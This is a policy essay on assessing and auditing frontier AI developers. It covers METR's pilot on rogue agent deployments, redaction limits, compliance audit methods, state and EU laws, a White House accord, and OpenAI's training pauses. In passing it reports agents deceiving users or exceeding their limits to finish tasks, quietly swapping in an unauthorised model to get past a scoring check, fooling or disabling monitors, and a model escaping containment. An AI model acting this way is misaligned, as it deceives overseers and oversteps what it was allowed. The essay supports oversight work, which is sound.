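METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. It also asked how well such a group could survive attempts to find it and shut it down. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation.

The means are the harmful actions that agents are able to take. METR tested agents on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks if they could easily check their progress. They were much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four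 days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, but made nothing in four attempts.

Motive concerns whether agents would attempt something harmful. To assess it, METR collected incidents from published documents, the companies' private reports to it and its own tests. It put little weight on benchmarks of models' tendencies or on artificial demonstrations of bad behavior. It rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user allowed and how much the agent had done to conceal it. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish or appear to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

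However, an agent's motive can be as ordinary as finishing a task. In one test that 80,000 Hours recounts, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model, but the account for it had run out of credit. Opus noticed that the scoring checked only the final output, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. An agent that needs more computing power to finish its work could similarly take some of the company's without permission.

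Opportunity depends on the company's safeguards. Trusting monitors that read a model's reasoning means trusting the companies' assurance that their models don't think in neuralese. METR partly checked this by measuring how models performed on four benchmarks when they couldn't write out their reasoning. This is a good way to handle a claim that an assessor can't verify directly. The monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behavior, but their quality varied, and METR found that a determined agent could fool or disable them. Part of this evidence came from the three-week exercise inside Anthropic described earlier.

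METR concluded that agents at the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months. 80,000 Hours said that models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity at every company studied, which is a stronger claim than METR's "plausibly".

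Separating means, motive and opportunity is useful because a rogue deployment needs all three, so an assessor can say which one is keeping the risk low. In early 2026 the risk was low mostly because agents lacked the means. They already had a motive to take resources, and the monitoring had gaps, but they were too clumsy to exploit those gaps for long. Developers are working hard to make agents better at planning, so this protection will probably be the first to disappear. A government that received such a report should require better monitoring immediately instead of waiting for an assessment that finds the agents competent.

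In its current work at OpenAI, Apollo Research will assess four narrower claims, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim is the most relevant to internal deployment. One well-documented incident would disprove it, but a lack of incidents supports it only to the extent that the monitoring would have caught one.

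### What the companies could leave out

METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and it explains why.

A company could leave for any reason until it approved the use of its information, and METR would not announce that it had left. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst monitoring had quit after reading its private report, the public report would have described only the other four and given readers too favorable a picture of the industry. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility gave METR a reason to keep every company comfortable, even if none threatened to leave.

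The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Those judgements were probably right in most cases, but an outsider with a different view of what matters can't check them.

METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Dropping weak claims is reasonable, but the report could gradually become biased in the companies' favor if weak claims that flatter them stay in because nobody complains.

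Finally, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies on capability or safety. This probably made it easier to recruit them all, but it leaves out some of the information most useful to a government. An official who learns that monitoring varies in quality, but not which company's is worst, doesn't know which company to inspect next.

### The questionnaire

Ajeya Cotra, who led the project with her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk, has explained on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, how the questionnaire worked. METR could ask only narrow questions that it had justified in advance, so the team had to work out the structure of its argument about risk before seeing the evidence. Every question had to relate to misalignment in a way that a company would recognise at a glance.

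Asking specific questions works well for dangers the assessor already knows about, such as models that reason in neuralese, but badly for new ones. Suppose a company had started letting agents approve one another's changes to its code. METR would have found out only if it had thought to ask, whereas an engineer describing an ordinary week's work might have mentioned it unprompted.

After lawyers and communications staff had reviewed the answers, METR received what Cotra calls a "Very Official Response". Such an answer can be true and still leave out what matters. For example, METR's view of monitoring rests partly on the companies' statement that they did not *intentionally* train models' reasoning to look legible, which does not rule out the accidental training mentioned earlier. An assessor who could talk to the engineers would ask what accidents had happened and how anyone had noticed.

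Confidentiality also made METR's own analysis worse. For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had sent. Once the redactions were finished and the group could consult more people, many new considerations and ways of framing the problem came up. By then it was late to ask the companies new questions. A government assessor should clear a few outside reviewers at the start, so they can challenge the analysis while the companies are still answering questions.

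The companies' caution is understandable. They were volunteers, and answering a request to "describe your training process" would mean sharing some of their most valuable secrets. METR could promise confidentiality but had little else to offer in return. A government with the secure rooms and clearances described earlier would have a stronger case for asking such questions.

### Reviewing the company's own risk report

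A cheaper approach is for the developer to assess itself and then ask outsiders to review the result, as Anthropic has done several times. The developer's staff know where to look for evidence, and a published argument gives reviewers specific claims to criticise.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

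A reviewer who sees only the developer's document can't tell what the developer left out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing.

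Two weeks later, METR published a review of another section of the same risk report, for which it had seen much more of Anthropic's internal data. That section concerned a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic believed its models had not reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A government needs to know whether an opinion like that rests on the company's own data or only on the company's account of it.

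### What has followed the pilot

METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. By early December no second report covering the four companies appears to have come out.

The closest thing to such an assessment is a study of how much AI is speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it, with access to test scores for every model Anthropic had built, information about training, and interviews with researchers. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

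Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still disclose that this had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring over the summer. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page internal report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the assessors could not disclose what it had removed.

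The terms and results varied a great deal within a single year:

| Assessment | What METR saw | Company's control over the public text | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, May | Internal models; written answers | No veto; could remove its own non-public facts or leave silently | Some supporting details, often unmarked |
| Anthropic's misalignment section, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and unlimited redaction | Nothing |
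| OpenAI's monitoring, October 22 | Code, documents, some technical staff | Summary only; undisclosed redactions | The detail in the 61-page report |
| Anthropic's research speed, November 5 | Internal test scores, training information, interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say so | Most of the best evidence |

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but removed nothing from it, probably because METR had seen only a document that Anthropic itself wrote. The study with much deeper access had the most material removed. A report with nothing removed therefore doesn't necessarily show that the company was open, and an official should always ask what the assessor saw before asking how much the company removed.

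Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

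Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of this evidence as possible. She thinks it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Publishing the evidence would let companies copy one another's safety practices, let outside scientists join the debate, and expose an assessor that was incompetent or too friendly to the companies.

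Each argument is right about a different kind of evidence. A result showing that a certain monitor misses half of all misbehavior mainly helps other companies choose better monitors. The details of a new training method mainly help them go faster, so a government trying to slow development has no reason to want those details published. But McCandlish's argument is not a reason to leave them out of the full report for cleared officials.

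The missing second round also matters because Anthropic isn't the only company speeding up its research with AI. OpenAI later published its own findings, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they showed only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. Anthropic may really be accelerating more, or the difference could come from the measurements, since METR used scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and OpenAI assessed itself. One assessor applying the same method to both companies could have settled much of this.

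### A checklist for a mandatory assessment

A government can keep the order of METR's pilot and change the terms. Someone judging a finished assessment can use the same list.

1. *Nobody can leave.* Every frontier developer takes part as a condition of training frontier models. If one stops cooperating, the assessor publishes its report anyway, with the date on which the answers stopped.
2. *The assessor can ask open questions.* She might begin with "How did you train your most capable model?", "What can your agents do without a person's approval?" and "What has gone wrong since the last assessment?" The people who do the work answer her, and she can ask them more. Lawyers may mark an answer as secret but may not rewrite it. Anthropic already encourages employees to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News'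 *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.
3. *She keeps a log of refusals.* Each entry gives the request, the date, the company's reason and the conclusion that the refusal weakens. Officials see the whole log, and the public sees the number of refusals and their general subjects. METR's table of evidence it couldn't discuss is a good start, but it covers only what METR saw and couldn't publish. The log also has to cover what the company never showed her.
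4. *The standard for redaction is fixed in advance.* The access agreement already limits the grounds for redaction, and the limits should be the same for every developer. "Could help a rival train a more capable model" is a reasonable ground in a slowdown. "Embarrassing" and "not relevant enough" are not.
5. *Every company gets the same core tests, and the assessor publishes the results side by side.* She has to choose the measure with care. If she counted incidents, the company with the best monitoring might look worst, because it would find the most. It is fairer to plant examples of misbehavior in each company's records and compare how many the monitors catch.
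6. *Flattering and unflattering claims need equally good evidence.* A second assessor can check this by reading a sample of the claims that the first one dropped.
7. *A new internal model can trigger an early assessment.* 80,000 Hours describes METR's method as one to repeat every six months. Anthropic finished training three models in about four months, so an assessor on that schedule could miss a whole generation. A developer should have to notify her when its staff start using a model clearly more capable than the last one she examined.

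The list is practical only if there are enough people to do the work. If METR's four researchers worked full time at Anthropic, their study took 44 person-weeks. At that rate, assessing five developers twice a year would take 440 person-weeks, or about ten people working all year. But the study covered only one question about one company. A full assessment would also have to cover security, monitoring and the behavior of every internal model, so the work might easily take 30 or 40 people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR already struggles to hire enough researchers. A government that can't find more might begin with the developer with the most capable internal models, and give the others a shorter version of the same questions until it has trained more staff.

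## Checking a developer against the rules

A compliance audit compares what a developer did with what the rules required. It is narrower than a risk assessment, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same company. Suppose a developer tests every new model for hacking skill on schedule, publishes the results on time and guards its model weights as the rules require. It also lets several thousand AI agents change one another's code overnight with nobody watching, because no rule covers agents. This developer would pass its audit despite being dangerous. Another developer that publishes the safety report for a small, harmless model four days late breaks a rule without making anyone less safe.

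A government that is buying time needs compliance audits to tell whether developers are following its rules, and risk assessments to tell what the rules have missed. A breach is also easier to punish than a danger, because the government only has to prove that the developer broke a rule, not how risky the model was. A compliance auditor should state in every report that she did not assess safety, because a company that passes will be tempted to advertise the result as if she had.

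### From a rule to an opinion

An auditor first turns each rule into criteria, which are statements that are clearly true or false of a particular event. For example, a rule that two people must approve any access to a model's weights might become: "For every access between January 1 and June 30, the records show approval by two employees, neither of whom is the person who received access, dated before the access began." The original rule left open whether the person asking could count as one of the two, and whether approval could come afterwards. The government that wrote the rule should settle such points before the audit starts. If the auditor settles them alone, the developer will dispute her reading once it hears the result.

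She then names the evidence that would show whether each criterion is met. Here she needs the access log, the approval records and a staff list. Checking each log entry against the approvals will reveal unapproved accesses, but not ones missing from the log. To find those, she looks for copies of the weights on the company's machines and asks to see the log entry for each one.

There are often too many records to read, so auditors take samples. Suppose the log has 4,000 entries, and five of them had no approval. If she checks a random fraction *f* of the entries, the chance that she misses all *k* bad ones is roughly

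(1 − *f*)^*k*.

If she checks 300 entries, *f* is 7.5 percent and she has a 68 percent chance of missing all five. She would have to check about 1,800 entries to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A random sample usually reveals common faults, such as sloppy paperwork, but it can easily miss the rare ones that matter here. A short program can instead compare all 4,000 entries with the approvals. She can then focus on the exceptions and on accesses by the few people who can edit the log.

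Next she judges whether each deviation is material, meaning it could change the decision of someone who relies on her report. The number of deviations is a poor guide, because a single unapproved copy of the weights on a laptop is material, while two hundred approvals signed an hour late may not be. But small deviations can add up. If the approvers accept every request within seconds, day and night, nobody is really checking, and the whole control has failed even though each entry looks correct.

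Finally, the auditor issues an opinion. Financial auditors use four kinds, which would work for AI too. If she finds that the developer complied, she gives a clean opinion. If she finds that it complied except in certain matters, she gives a qualified opinion that names them, and if she finds that it did not comply, she gives an adverse opinion. She issues a disclaimer if she couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion. Disclaimers will be common in AI as long as developers can withhold records. A government should hold a refusal to hand over records against the developer, and it should treat a disclaimer the developer caused much like an adverse opinion.

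### A worked example: the capability ceiling

Suppose the law says: "No developer may train a model above the capability ceiling without approval."

An auditor can't apply this rule as written. Nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until the developer has trained it, so a developer could exceed the ceiling in good faith and ask for approval afterwards. It's also unclear whether "train" includes further training of a finished model, whether "above" refers to the best estimate of the model's score or the top of its margin of error, and whether one approval covers one training run or all of them.

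Suppose the regulator measures capability on a single index, sets the ceiling at 170 points and issues these criteria (all the figures in this example are invented):

1. The developer registers every training run that brings a model's total computing above 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and all later training.
2. Before each registered run starts, the developer files a forecast of the model's final score, with a 95 percent interval.
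3. If the top of that interval is above 170, the developer has written approval for that particular run before it starts.
4. During the run, the developer gives the model the regulator's test every two weeks. If the top of the interval is above 170, it pauses training within 24 hours and waits for approval.
5. The developer can account for all the computing its chips performed.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model using the same cumulative count of computing and the same threshold of 10^26.

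The auditor examines one developer for the six months from January to June. Government inspectors have already counted its chips and found 100,000.

| Criterion | Evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | The register; job logs; interviews with staff who schedule training | Compare every job above the threshold with the register | The logs show 14 runs, most of them further training of existing models; all are on the register |
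| 2. Forecasts | Forecasts with the regulator's time stamps; start times of runs | Check all 14 | 12 on time; 2 filed two days late, for models far below the ceiling |
| 3. Approval before starting | Forecasts; approvals | Check all 14; have another team redo the three highest forecasts | No run needed approval; the new forecasts agree |
| 4. Pausing | Test results; job logs; staff messages | Check what happened in the 24 hours after each result; repeat three tests on saved copies | One run continued for nine days after it should have paused |
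| 5. Accounting | Chip count; records of use | Add up the recorded uses and compare them with the total | 1.5 percent of computing unexplained |

The auditor checks all 14 runs because sampling so few would save her little work and one bad run matters a great deal.

The most serious finding is that the developer did not pause training when the rules required it. On March 17, one model scored 168, with an interval from 165 to 171. The criterion refers to the top of the interval, so training should have stopped by March 18, but it continued until March 27. The developer argues that its best estimate was always below 170 and that nobody has shown that the model exceeded the ceiling. Both statements are true, but the developer still broke the rule. Staff messages show that researchers pointed out the problem on March 17 and that a manager told them to wait for the next test. The auditor considers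 this breach material, but not the two late forecasts, because the requirement to pause exists for this kind of result and the manager knowingly ignored it.

The unexplained computing takes some arithmetic. In 181 days, 100,000 chips can run for about 434.4 million chip-hours. The records explain 428 million, which leaves 6.4 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the missing time comes to

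6.4 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 9 × 10^24 operations.

The gap is about a tenth of what the developer would need to train a new model up to the registration threshold. But it would be enough for a good deal of further training on a model already above the threshold, and that training should be on the register. Careless record-keeping may well explain the gap, but the auditor can't show that it does, so she states how much she can rule out.

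Her finding might read:

The developer did not comply with the rule between January 1 and June 30. It continued one training run for ten days after a test showed that the model might exceed the ceiling (168, interval 165 to 171), although it was required to pause within 24 hours. A manager knew the result and chose to continue. We consider this material. The developer registered all 14 runs that appear in its logs, and none needed approval before it started. It filed two forecasts late, which we consider immaterial. We could not account for 1.5 percent of its computing, which is too little to train a new model that would need registration but enough to train an existing one further, so we cannot rule out an unregistered run. We did not assess how dangerous any of these models is.

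### Wording that an auditor can't apply

Small changes to the criteria would have changed this finding even if the developer had behaved the same way. If the fourth criterion had been worded "if the model exceeds the ceiling", the developer would have passed, because its best estimate was 168. If it had required the developer to pause "promptly", the two sides could have argued about whether ten days was prompt. If "training" had meant only the original run, most of the 14 runs would not have been on the register.

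The Illinois act has several phrases of this kind. A developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". A company whose researchers run a new model all day might claim this isn't extensive use because most of the staff don't have it yet. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations", but the act defines neither phrase, so one competent auditor might report a nine-day delay that another would leave out.

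Some vagueness is useful, though. A precise rule can become outdated, and a developer can see exactly how to avoid it. If the law requires a test every two weeks, a developer can plan runs that last 13 days. The National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls, with independent testing, may stay useful longer than detailed rules about how to build a model. A government can get some of the benefits of both by putting the general duty in the law and the numbers in guidance that the regulator can change within weeks. The auditor should also report every rule she couldn't apply, so the regulator knows what to rewrite.

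### What current laws require

Of the four sets of rules below, only the Illinois act requires developers to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws like it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

| Rules | Who checks | Against what | How often | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
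|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An outside auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | One section of the act, which includes the developer's own safety framework | Every year from 2028 | State officials and the public, after the developer's redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 | Auditors with state approval, if a developer wants one | Standards and methods that the auditors propose and the state reviews | No requirement | No duty to publish an audit | None for skipping an audit |
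| New York RAISE Act | State officials; no outside auditor | Duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents | No regular audit | The public sees the framework; the state sees incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The European Commission or experts it appoints; outside evaluators under the Code | Duties for models with "systemic risk" | When the Commission decides; for new models under the Code | Mainly the Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

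In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) listed New York and Illinois as states where legislators were considering annual third-party audits. Only Illinois enacted them. Its act otherwise closely follows the definitions and structure of New York's RAISE Act and of SB 53, California's main law on frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours in Illinois and New York, and within 15 days in California.

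#### California SB 813

Bommasani and colleagues had urged California to "trust but verify", partly through third-party evaluation. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to write criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as the first such framework in the nation, though the law does less than this suggests. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organizations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but may not accept payment that depends on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an organization that misrepresents its work, has a conflict of interest or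 lets its cybersecurity lapse. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports.

But SB 813 states that no developer has to hire one of these organizations. The main incentive to do so is that a court may consider an audit if someone later sues over harm, though the audit doesn't settle the case. Illinois requires audits but doesn't have a list of vetted auditors, as California will. A developer could meet the Illinois requirement by hiring an organization from California's list, and a government writing a national law should both require audits and keep a list of vetted auditors.

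#### The EU's power to appoint its own experts

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". By default this includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the relevant parts of the Act with the laws in California and New York, because all of them generally leave it to the developer to assess and disclose risks.

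Developers that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice also agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody qualified. These evaluations concern the model, so they don't replace an audit of whether the company followed its rules.

The Commission has a stronger power under Article 92 of the Act. Its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including source code. It may do this to investigate systemic risks, or when the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance. This is the only one of these arrangements in which the developer neither chooses nor pays the assessor. However, the Commission doesn't have to use this power at set intervals. The Act also mainly concerns models that companies offer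 in the EU, so it may not cover one that an American developer uses only internally.

#### The Illinois audit in detail

Other governments are likely to copy the Illinois audit, so its scope matters. The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed limits the audit to Section 10, though Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations. Section 10 covers the safety framework, the reports that accompany new models, and the summaries of risk from internal use that developers normally send to the state every three months. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The auditor may therefore have to check whether some of the company's public claims are true, which most compliance audits don't involve.

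The audit covers only one section of the act, and the rules on incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. If the auditor discovers that a developer failed to report a serious incident within 72 hours, that is not in itself a deviation from the audited section. She might still be able to report it as a breach of the developer's framework, which has to describe how the company responds to incidents. A government copying this law should extend the audit to all of the act's duties.

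The act protects the auditor's independence in some ways. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, payment can't depend on the result, and the lead auditor has to sign the report. The auditor also has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for her work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer still picks the auditor, pays her and can replace her the next year, the arrangement that produced so many false passes in Gujarat. The act doesn't say whether selling the developer other services counts as a financial interest. The developer may also restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. This is reasonable for real secrets, but it could prevent a second team from re-checking her work.

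The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the same redacted copy to the state. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and has to explain them as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the act allows the developer to redact that copy too. A regulator may therefore learn that the auditor found a material deviation without learning what it was.

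The penalties are also low. A developer that skips its first audit faces a fine of at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the act begins to apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a moderately thorough audit would cost about that much or more. Damage to the company's reputation and the $3 million limit for later violations may be stronger deterrents. But the EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover is much better suited to companies of this size.

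### Holding a company to its own framework

The Illinois act requires each large developer to write and comply with a safety framework, a document that sets out the company's own danger thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. The act itself doesn't set a capability ceiling or define which abilities are too dangerous. This fits a trend that *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) describes, in which AI providers increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems.

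A developer can be fined under the act for breaking its own framework, so specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. A company that promises two-person approval for every access to its weights breaks its framework if it skips approval once, while it is very hard to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate controls." The act limits this problem by listing ten subjects that every framework must cover, and publication lets critics compare one company's promises with another's. But the act sets no minimum for how strict the promises must be.

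The rules also allow a developer to weaken a promise in its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The auditor therefore has to establish which version was in force on each day, and should list every change that made the framework less strict. Otherwise a developer could follow this procedure to drop half its safeguards during the year and still get a clean opinion.

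Definitions can have a similar effect. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each model "before deployment". Its staff start using a model in May, the company tests it in July, and customers get it in August. Under the Illinois definition, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so the company has kept its promise even though its staff used the untested model for two months.

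The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization, has studied how outsiders could check whether companies keep such promises. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues argue that these reviews can make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and can reassure people inside and outside the company that they do. They also warn that reviews cost money, risk leaks, and can damage a company's reputation, but they think companies can partly reduce these problems by borrowing practices from other industries.

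The paper then goes through six practical questions: who does the review, what information they use, how they judge compliance, how much the company discloses, how the findings affect the development and release of models, and when the review happens. For each question it suggests minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches, which is useful for a company starting from nothing. A government could begin by requiring at least the minimalist versions and raise the requirements as auditors gain experience.

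When reviews are voluntary, a company that publishes a bad one can look worse than a competitor that never allowed a review, which discourages companies from volunteering. Requiring every developer to publish removes this disadvantage, but an annual review can still come too late. It may find in December that a company skipped a required test in February, after the model has been on sale for nine months. For the few promises that matter most, such as testing before release, the auditor should check compliance before the company goes ahead, and leave the rest for the annual review.

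Even a perfect review can show only that the company did what it chose to promise. In a slowdown, the government has to write the most important criteria itself, starting with the ceiling, and let each company's framework cover how the company meets them.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump now uses for AI). Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that it calls for at each company:

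- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack systems or gain access to them in unexpected ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

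The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and the vice president praised that approach on the day of the signing, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The National Law Review argues in more detail for the Accord's sequence of management controls, internal testing, outside testing and board oversight, which banks and public companies have long used. Developers know things about their models that regulators don't, and a board committee can bring a safety problem to directors who are able to overrule a manager rushing a release. The article also says that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps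 into law, so the Accord could be a first draft of regulation.

The banking comparison leaves out much of what makes bank audits work, including legal standards, official examiners and penalties. The Accord has none of these, although Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, how to test the controls, whether anyone outside the company will see the report or what the board committee must do about a serious problem. Without criteria, the third layer can't be a compliance audit in the usual sense, because the auditor can only compare the company's controls with what the company or the auditor thinks they should achieve.

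Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells AI assurance services, makes a similar criticism in *Schellman CEO* (2026). She writes that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments that differ vastly in rigor. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is reviewing, or give the assessor a task so narrow that customers mistake a limited result for approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, open methods, independent reviews of the assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation.

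Desai has a commercial interest in stricter standards, which would bring work to firms like hers. But the gaps she describes are real, and the National Law Review lists most of them too. Her accreditation proposal is more self-interested, because a rule modelled on existing audit firms could exclude newer organizations that understand frontier models better. A government can limit that risk by basing accreditation on tests of skill, such as finding faults planted in a practice company, instead of on years in the assurance business.

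The signatories have since agreed on some dates. They met members of the administration's AI task force on December 3, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's announcement. By December 31, the companies will form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have independent board committees meet to review compliance. The announcement did not name any auditors.

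Some companies may say they already have one. Anthropic and OpenAI have the embedded evaluators described earlier, but most of them study the models or the risks the models pose. METR's planned further test of OpenAI's monitoring is closer to the third layer, since it would examine whether a control works.

The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls, so an audit firm may agree on a fee and a scope before anyone knows what it will be checking. The White House says the auditors will "monitor model safety", whereas the Accord asks them to assess whether the company's own monitoring works. A firm that did both would be auditing its own work. The contracts could still fix these problems by limiting auditors to assessing the company's monitoring and letting them revise the scope once the standards exist.

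The federal government may still supply some of the missing standards. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days run from the president's announcement on October 4, the report is due around February 1, 2027, a day after the companies' own deadline for minimum standards.

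## Verifying that the slowdown is being kept

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced another pause. A government that is buying time will hear many claims like these, from its own developers and from other countries, and will need a way to check them.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), claimed only a partial pause. The company said it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment" while it tightened security and monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the statement came out. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did some work on GPT-6 Astra. The statement gives no start or end date for the two weeks. Fortune's headline,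 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), could leave a reader thinking that all training had stopped, though the article says that only "some aspects" did.

The September pause is harder to date. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to halt training of its latest models on Friday, September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a separate incident on September 20, in which a research model escaped a restricted training environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI later said it had resumed on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began, which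 puts the start on September 20. Perhaps OpenAI stopped one run that day and the rest on the 25th, in which case most of the training was paused for six days.

OpenAI didn't announce the restart until October 23, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. For 22 days, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought training was still paused. OpenAI had said only that it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, so outsiders couldn't work out when that would be.

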